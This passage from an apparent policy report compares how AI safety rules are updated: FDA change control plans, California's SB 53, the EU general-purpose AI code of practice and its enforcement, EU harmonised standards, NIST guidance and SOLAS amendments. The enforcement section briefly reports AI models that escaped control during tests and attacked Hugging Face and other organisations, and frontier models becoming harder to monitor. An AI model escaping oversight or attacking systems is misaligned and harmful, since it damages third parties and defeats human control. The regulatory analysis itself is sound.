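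The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts. The maker lists the modifications it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each, covering the data, retraining method, tests and how updates reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make any change that follows it without a new application.

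A change control plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might allow retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version still catches at least 90% of strokes on a fixed test set. The maker could immediately release any version that passes, but it would have to ask the FDA before lowering the pass mark to 85%. The AI developer in the earlier example could drop one of its two outside teams by amending its own document, whereas under a change control plan it would need the regulator's consent.

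| | Framework under SB 53 | RAISE Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | About one year from bill to entry into force | About nine months to signature, in force a year later | Three years and eight months from the FDA's first proposal to the statute, then two years to final guidance for AI |
| How often revisable | At any time, with a review at least yearly | Frameworks at any time; state rules when the office sees a need | Planned changes at any time; the plan itself after a new FDA review |
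| Who may revise | The developer | The developer, within rules the state office may add | The maker within the plan, the FDA beyond it |
| Direction so far | Statute unchanged; AB 1 would tighten it | Loosened before its duties began | More freedom for makers, within limits the FDA approves |
| Outside check | Attorney general, after the fact | A new state office | FDA approval in advance, inspections later |

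The FDA first proposed the idea in April 2019, so the rule was slow to arrive. But once a plan is in place, the only process delay for a change within it is the time the maker takes to test it.

The approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A stroke detector has one intended use and a measurable error rate, and its maker can list the changes it expects. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developers often discover new abilities only after training. A plan loose enough to cover unforeseen abilities would give the regulator little control. The FDA can also keep a device off the market, but SB 53 gives no California agency that power over AI models. A state could adopt a narrower version in which it approves certain safeguards, bars the developer from weakening them without permission, and leaves the developer free to improve everything else. The state would first need staff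 who can judge whether those safeguards are effective.

### Models that keep learning in use

Change control plans grew out of the FDA's concern about software that keeps learning after it reaches hospitals. Frontier AI laws would face the same problem if general-purpose models kept updating their weights while people used them. SB 53 requires developers to publish their main public report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but a model that changes a little every day has no obvious release date after the first.

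SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, and doesn't specify which earlier version the developer should use for comparison. Suppose a company counts a gain of five points on a test of dangerous biological knowledge as substantial, and its model gains a tenth of a point with each daily update. If the company compares every version with the previous day's, it never has to report, even though the model scores ten points higher after 100 days. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it has to report on day 50.

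Testing would also have trouble keeping up. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and a model updated daily would change seven to fourteen times in that period. If the model also learned separately for each customer, there would be thousands of versions, and testing one would reveal little about the others. Some systems improve by storing notes or gaining access to new tools, without changing their weights, so a developer could reasonably argue that it had not modified the model.

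Release is already a poor trigger for safety reports on models that don't learn in use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so no release report was due when it did the damage. AB 1 would require an assessment earlier, before internal use, but that requirement still depends on there being a moment when a finished model goes into service.

Calendar-based duties avoid that assumption. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal risk whether or not the developer has released anything, and SB 27 would require monthly reports on the same basis. At a four-month doubling time, a model could gain a quarter of a doubling between monthly reports and three-quarters of one between quarterly reports. For a model that updates daily, a better trigger would be a limit on how far its measured capabilities may drift from the last version that outsiders examined. The developer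 would have to run automated tests with every update, and stop the learning or restore an earlier version whenever the model crossed the limit.

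## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union also makes developers write their own safety frameworks, but its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail what a framework must contain. The code ties many duties to changes in a model's capabilities as well as to its release, so it partly avoids the problem of models that keep changing after they go into service.

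### Broad duties and a detailed code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how often to repeat them or how many days a company has to report an incident.

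A code of practice, drafted with industry and outside experts, describes one accepted way to meet a broadly worded legal duty. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few with the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting write that they expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

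This arrangement lets the Act use wording that goes out of date slowly. The details are in the code of practice, which officials and companies can replace without amending the Act.

### What signing changes

A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, made this possible by confirming that the code was adequate. The Commission accepts adherence as evidence of compliance, although the code isn't law, and according to its *General FAQ* (2025), it focuses its enforcement on whether signatories do what the code describes. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that signatories still get no presumption of conformity. That stronger protection would come with harmonised standards, the intended longer-term way to show compliance.

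A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties under the Act. It must explain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, how its own measures meet those duties. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the code's in a gap analysis, and warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

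Companies can also sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. The Commission lists 21 other signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Any signatory can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company that dislikes a stricter code could presumably decline and prove compliance without it.

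### A year of drafting

The Commission launched the drafting in July 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the work through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

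The process delay, from the start of drafting to 2 August 2025, when the duties began, was a little over a year. That is about three doublings of capability if capability doubles every four months, and 1.7 if it doubles every seven. The missed deadline alone accounts for more than half a doubling at the faster rate. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, which brings the total delay to about two years, or six doublings at the faster rate and 3.4 at the slower.

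A year is still fairly quick for a text of this size, and less than the 17 months California will probably need to correct SB 53. But the transition rules add a long delay for models already on the market. The drafting experts' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models the chapter was meant to cover. All three were on the market before August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring such models into compliance. Newer models will almost certainly have replaced them by then.

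### How the chapter updates itself

Each signatory writes and revises its own safety framework, as under SB 53, but the code restricts what the framework can contain. For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and justifies the remaining risk, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later gains in capability. It may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

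A company must reassess its framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, that suggests its models pose an unacceptable risk. A company may therefore have to reassess its framework after an accident at a competitor, even if no regulator tells it to.

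In the earlier example, a company weakened a safeguard a week before release by requiring one outside testing team instead of two. Under the code, the company would have to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new framework, with reasons for the change, within five business days of approving it. The weaker version would also have to remain "at least state-of-the-art", and SB 53 has no comparable minimum.

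For each model, the company also writes a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, or if further training, new tools or more computation at run time materially change what the model can do, the company must repeat the risk assessment and update the report. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must do both before offering the changed model to customers.

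The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. A company can skip an update if, for instance, the model hasn't changed since the last report or a more capable model will take its place within a month. The model is compared with the version in its last report rather than the previous day's version, so gradual gains from continuous learning also count as changes.

These reports can stay much more current than the code. The code treats 20 business days, or about a month, as enough time for most evaluations. If a company takes a month to prepare each report and issues one every six months, the information in it is four months old on average, long enough for one doubling at the four-month rate.

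Companies must also forecast, in their frameworks, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They must give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution and state their assumptions. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance of reaching its next tier for cyberattacks within a year, and the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build. Both the company and the AI Office can see from the forecast that work should start almost at once. The process delay starts at recognition, so a good forecast can offset much of it by moving recognition ahead of the capability. But good forecasts are hard to make. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon looked much too low within weeks.

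The code's broadest means of staying current is the phrase "state of the art", which it applies to evaluations, risk modelling and the framework as a whole. The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers have already accepted. When researchers develop a better test, a signatory may have to adopt it without any amendment to the code. But the standard is relative, and as METR's task set showed, a test can be among the best available and still fail to find a model's limits. The code requires a safety margin that is meant to cover this uncertainty, but each company chooses its own.

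### What only a new text can change

Other parts of the chapter, including the list of four risks that every signatory must assess, the reporting deadlines and the minimum security measures, stay fixed until a revision. For example, signatories must protect their models against attackers without state backing, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If AI tools let such a team do the work of a hundred people, the description would understate the threat. Signatories must also consider their models' current and expected capabilities when they set their security goals, which reduces the problem.

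The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, though a review can end without any change. If the office issued a new version only every two years and again took a year to draft each one, the text would be six doublings behind on average at the four-month rate, like the quick statute in the earlier table. Cutting the drafting time to six months would reduce that to 4.5.

The drafting experts recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". The European Commission adopted the two-year interval and says it may propose a streamlined process. In its questions and answers on the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission neither announces a revision nor sets out an emergency procedure.

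| | Text of the code | A signatory's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make | About one year | Due at least two weeks before a covered model's release |
| How often revisable | Review at least every two years | At any time, with an assessment at least every 12 months |
| Who may revise | AI Office organises the revision, and each signatory chooses whether to sign | The signatory |
| Direction so far | No revision since July 2025 | Mixed at Anthropic, mostly tighter at Google DeepMind |
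| Outside check | Commission and AI Board judge whether it is adequate | AI Office, with unredacted access |

### Software vulnerabilities as a test case

In 2026, AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The letter describes a seismic shift in risk as new models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

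The code already covered this development. Cyber offence is one of its four named risks, and the description includes "automated vulnerability discovery". Measure 2.1 therefore requires every signatory to assess the capability, whether or not the company thinks its model has it.

Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where its model, working alone, can find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in 20% of a set of test programs. Its current model scores 12%, but the score rises to 26% after the company builds a tool that lets the model run and debug code.

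Measure 7.6 applies because access to a new tool has materially changed the model's capabilities. The company must complete a full assessment before customers get the tool. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art tests, and the code's appendix on evaluations requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched for them and found none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. Under Measure 4.2, the company can release the tool only if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It might first offer the tool only to people who maintain widely used software, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

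If the model later contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, Measure 9.3 requires the company to report it within five days, or within two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that finds out late, as California alleges OpenAI did, has a later deadline.

The code's deadline is less exact when nobody has deliberately changed the model. If outside researchers found that a model already on sale could reach 26% with better instructions, the company would have to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time".

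None of these steps requires revising the code, even if the score rises to 90%. The code would need revision to set the same tier for every company, or to give software maintainers a fixed head start before any model of this kind goes on general sale. Without a revision, each company picks its own percentage and safeguards, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions while both following the code.

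### Guidance between revisions

The AI Office can also influence how companies apply the existing text. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where the companies discuss a consistent approach to the code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, part of the group's 17 July 2026 meeting covered marginal-risk clauses, such as the one that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. The AI Office told the companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It also presented ways to learn about risks from how people use a model after release.

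This kind of guidance needs no new drafting round. It addresses the weakness in company frameworks that competition is most likely to worsen, which no US state law regulates. But "exceptional" is open to interpretation, and an oral position in a meeting with the companies is harder for outsiders to examine than a published amendment. Dickinson makes the same complaint about US agencies that replace formal rules with guidance.

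Formal guidance has been slower. The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code. It interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and adds a detailed checklist.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block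 market access*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack | 0 |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 34 |
| 9 October | Press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents | 80 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 136 |

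The August requests went to a range of companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request gets another one and can then be fined for not answering.

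In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission then asked more questions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office asked because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

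By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The code says a model report should describe a closely related change, when a model's reasoning becomes harder for humans to read.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's report that investigations could begin that month or slip to January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. California had sued OpenAI by then. The comparison with California is a little unfair, because the Commission received its powers only after the attack. But at the four-month doubling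 rate, capability would more than double in 136 days.

It is unclear how the Commission first heard of the attack. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post.

The legal basis for a case is also uncertain. The Act exempts research, and the attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered all happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research,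 but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

The code commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including during development before release. A revised code could state this commitment more forcefully, but it couldn't remove the Act's exemption for pre-release development. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the code's commitments for that period may be little more than voluntary promises, and closing the gap would require changing the Act.

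Staffing limits what the AI Office can do even where the law is clear. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The drafting experts had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40. It also reports criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who thinks the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing field.

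### Too demanding or too trusting

Industry critics object that the code demands more than the Act does. Meta made this argument when it declined to sign in July 2025. The European Commission says the code doesn't create new obligations or extend existing ones. Formally, the Commission is right, because a company can comply with the Act in another way without signing.

The objection has some force in practice. Article 55 doesn't mention forecasts of future risk tiers, a healthy risk culture or 20 business days for an evaluation, yet a company that rejects the code may still have to explain how its own measures compare with these. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code informs the Commission's assessment of companies that haven't signed. Without such a document, though, companies would have to guess what Article 55 requires,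 and they would probably learn the answer only from an investigation.

Safety experts make nearly the opposite complaint, that providers still assess their own compliance. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The AI governance research organisation GovAI finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Companies use different methods and baselines, so the AI Office can't easily compare results across companies. In their tests, companies have also focused less on trusted-access programmes, which give selected users a version of the model that may pose different risks.

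The more serious criticism for safety is that the code prescribes the process of risk management in great detail but leaves each company to set its own risk tiers, test its own model and decide what risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators are only a partial remedy, because a company that can't find qualified ones after a proper search may proceed without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

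The AI Office can test models itself, which no California agency can do under SB 53, but it may not have the staff to do so often enough. If ten companies each released four leading models a year, the office would receive 40 new model reports annually, plus updates. That is slightly more than one new report per person in a unit of 36, which also has to investigate incidents, advise companies and prepare the next version of the code.

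## Technical standards delegated to expert bodies

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that an expert body outside government writes at the Commission's request. Following one gives a company a legal presumption of compliance, which the code of practice does not. Engineers can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature, which seems to suit a fast-moving technology, but the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took almost 41 months, slightly longer than the Act itself took.

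### Why legislators hand over the detail

Since 1985, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act follows this pattern. It requires high-risk AI systems, with uses ranging from hiring to critical infrastructure, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Legislators have neither the time nor the knowledge to decide what is appropriate for each use. People who build and test these systems are better placed to decide, and they can revise the standards when better methods appear.

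Standards give companies certainty about how to comply. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. If the EU has approved a standard for testing accuracy, the firm runs the tests and keeps the records, and the authorities presume that it has met the accuracy requirement. Without a standard, the firm has to devise its own tests and defend them.

### From request to Official Journal

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies. For AI it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's experts draft a text and try to reach consensus on it. CEN and CENELEC then open a public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. Once the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final version.

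The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law and review drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

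### JTC 21 misses its deadlines

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up drafting |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, the first standard |
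| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The Commission sent its first request fourteen months before the Act was published, so the committee began work while legislators were still negotiating the requirements. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that by April 2025, the month of the first deadline, the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026.

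CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan to speed up delayed standards. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They called these measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

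Skipping the vote saves time, but the first edition may then contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. The committee is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, and that version will need its own assessment and citation.

By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI, including procedures for documentation and for controlling an AI system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

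### Where the time went

The delay for EN 18286 can be divided by stage. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of adoption and citation, and CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 update puts the start of the enquiry in the following weeks.

| Stage | Approximate length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Request to start of public enquiry | 29 months | 71% |
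| Enquiry to adoption | 9 months | 21% |
| Adoption to citation | 3 months | 8% |

The whole process took about ten doublings of capability at the four-month rate, and almost six at the seven-month rate.

Most of this time went into drafting. Legal review took little of it, though more than the last row suggests, because a dozen officials had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and the Commission's observers tried to catch legal problems while the committee was writing. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for officials from the member states, JTC 21 explained that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee, whose participants came from over 20 countries, was therefore short of drafting experience more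 than people.

Unsettled science probably matters more for the standards that are still missing. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that ISO 27001, the widely used information security standard, governs how an organisation manages itself, whereas an AI standard must also address how a model behaves. A model's behaviour can change with prompts or data that nobody tested. EN 18286 is closer to ISO 27001, and its drafters could build on decades of experience with quality management. The committee's other subjects include bias, datasets and cybersecurity, where experts have less agreed evidence and so more to disagree about.

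### How the Digital Omnibus moved the legal deadlines

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and amended the Act to postpone them. It cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

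| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards or other aids were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. The final deal made the dates fixed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons and the text that followed. A floating date would have let the slowest drafting group decide when the law began and given companies with experts on the committee a reason not to hurry. But Parliament and the Council have already moved a fixed date once, so companies may expect them to do it again.

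Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends, because the duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

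Missing standards can also make the law stricter. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the Omnibus allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. EN 18286 covers the company's management rather than the AI system, so no manufacturer could have met that condition in October 2026.

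The Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. EU legislators postponed the duties much faster than the experts could write the details. A sixteen-month delay may do less damage for hiring software than the growth in capability suggests, because that software spreads only as fast as employers adopt it, but the same delay would be harder to defend for frontier models.

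### Frontier models have no standards to wait for

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's research note, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It referred companies to the code of practice instead. The Omnibus requires further requests, but these are meant to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and older product laws together, so they add to the work on high-risk uses.

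If the Commission asked for a standard on frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the citation would appear in mid-2030. Experts would also have to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities, and METR's experience suggests that such tests can become outdated within months. The case for waiting is fairly good. A committee could first standardise matters that change more slowly, such as how to document an evaluation or report an incident, and leave the choice of tests to a document that is easier to revise.

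### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the missing detail itself, in documents called common specifications. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is at least equivalent.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and no standards body accepted the request, the bodies missed the deadline, the result didn't match the request, or it didn't adequately address fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission can't adopt them if a standard covering the requirement has already been cited or is expected to be within a reasonable time. A committee of member states' representatives votes on the specifications, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised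 standard on the same subject.

For high-risk systems, the missed April 2025 deadline met one of the conditions for adopting common specifications, but JTC 21's promise to deliver soon made it harder to argue that no standard was expected. The Omnibus lists common specifications among the aids that were late, so the Commission had apparently not adopted any by July 2026. To write them, its officials would also have had to settle the same technical disputes with fewer experts.

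Article 41 covers general-purpose models, but the Commission can't yet use common specifications as a fallback for them because it must first request a standard and wait for that request to fail. It could set a short deadline, perhaps twelve months, and prepare its own text in the meantime. That would make common specifications a real alternative, though companies and standards bodies might reasonably complain that the Commission had never expected the committee to succeed.

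### NIST publishes faster but binds nobody

In the United States, much of the government's guidance on AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Department of Commerce. Congress ordered an AI risk management framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published version 1.0 two years later. NIST completed a supplement on generative AI in 270 days, the deadline set by President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, followed by a second draft within six months. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It continues to work on voluntary standards, and it tests models by agreement with their developers.

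NIST asks for public comments on its framework, but it decides on the text itself, without a vote by national bodies. Companies also have less reason to fight over each sentence because they can ignore the framework, which Wasi and colleagues describe as having no binding force.

A law or contract can give a technical standard legal effect. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. This is a fairly weak link because the developer decides how much to adopt. Texas's 2025 AI law creates a stronger link by offering a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI supplement.

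Governments can also use purchasing to get developers to follow technical standards. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A 2021 executive order and later procurement rules made it a de facto requirement for suppliers, without a treaty or a general law. A government that buys AI models could require developers to follow the current guidance on testing. It could change the terms with each new contract, but developers that don't sell to the government would be unaffected.

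### Fixed and current editions

A law can refer to an outside document in two ways. A fixed reference names one edition, and later editions have no legal effect until someone amends the law or regulation. A current-edition reference, which lawyers call dynamic or ambulatory, automatically adopts each new edition.

When US federal agencies incorporate a document into a regulation, they must cite a specific edition, which can keep very old rules in force. In 2022 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to update a regulation on forklift trucks that still referred to a design standard from 1969. Engineers had revised the standard many times, but the agency needed a new rulemaking to adopt any of the changes. EU citations also refer to specific editions. The Official Journal cites EN 18286:2026, so a 2028 edition would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission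 had assessed and cited it.

The Texas defence depends on the current edition of NIST's supplement, so it will change whenever NIST revises it. The main objection to such references is that legislators hand over power without knowing how the standards body will use it. If NIST removed a risk from its supplement, the defence would become easier to use, even though Texas legislators had not voted on the change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework.

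The objection is stronger when a private body writes the rules. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for the rest. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the people they were regulating. An AI developer whose employees help write a testing standard has a similar conflict of interest.

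European critics make this complaint even about fixed references. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. When the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission said it held no documents showing them. This matters, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, because the standards bodies have to make choices about fundamental rights as well as technical questions. The inquiry led the Ombudsman to ask the Commission to improve transparency, a request announced on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

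The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission must monitor how they are made. If the EU automatically recognised every new edition, it would remove the Commission's final check. This is less troubling when a law treats following the standard only as a defence or a presumption of compliance, rather than a duty, since companies can comply in another way. But most will probably follow the standard because the alternative is riskier.

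### Tacit acceptance in shipping

International shipping uses a compromise between the two kinds of reference. The SOLAS convention (Safety of Life at Sea) has an annex of detailed rules on subjects such as fire protection and lifeboats. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, manages the treaty. Under the 1960 version, two-thirds of the governments that had joined had to formally accept an amendment before it took effect. Many never replied, so the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 failed to come into force.

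The 1974 version counts governments as accepting an amendment unless they object. Governments receive a proposed amendment at least six months before IMO's safety committee considers it. If two-thirds of the treaty governments present and voting adopt the amendment, governments normally have two years to object, though the vote can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the treaty's governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months after the objection period ends.

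An amendment therefore takes 30 months from adoption under the default period and about 18 under the shorter one. If governments adopted new fire rules in June 2026 with a one-year period, silence would count as acceptance in mid-2027 and the rules would apply from about January 2028. Shipbuilders know the date in advance and can prepare. A government that objects is not bound unless it withdraws its objection, so one reluctant state can't block the others. IMO normally groups amendments into a four-year cycle to spare the industry constant changes, with exceptions for urgent cases.

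| | EN 18286 | NIST's AI framework | SOLAS technical amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | About 41 months from request to citation | About two years | Usually 18 to 30 months after adoption, plus drafting |
| How often revisable | At any time, with a new citation for each edition | At any time | Normally every four years, sooner if urgent |
| Who may revise | CEN and CENELEC, subject to the Commission's assessment | NIST, under the administration's direction | Treaty governments through IMO |
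| Direction so far | No revision yet, but the duties it supports start later | Generative AI added in 2024; administration sought to drop some topics in 2025 | Mostly tighter, often after accidents |
| Outside check on compliance | National authorities, with prior outside assessment for some systems | None unless a law or contract adds one | The ship's flag state and inspectors in foreign ports |

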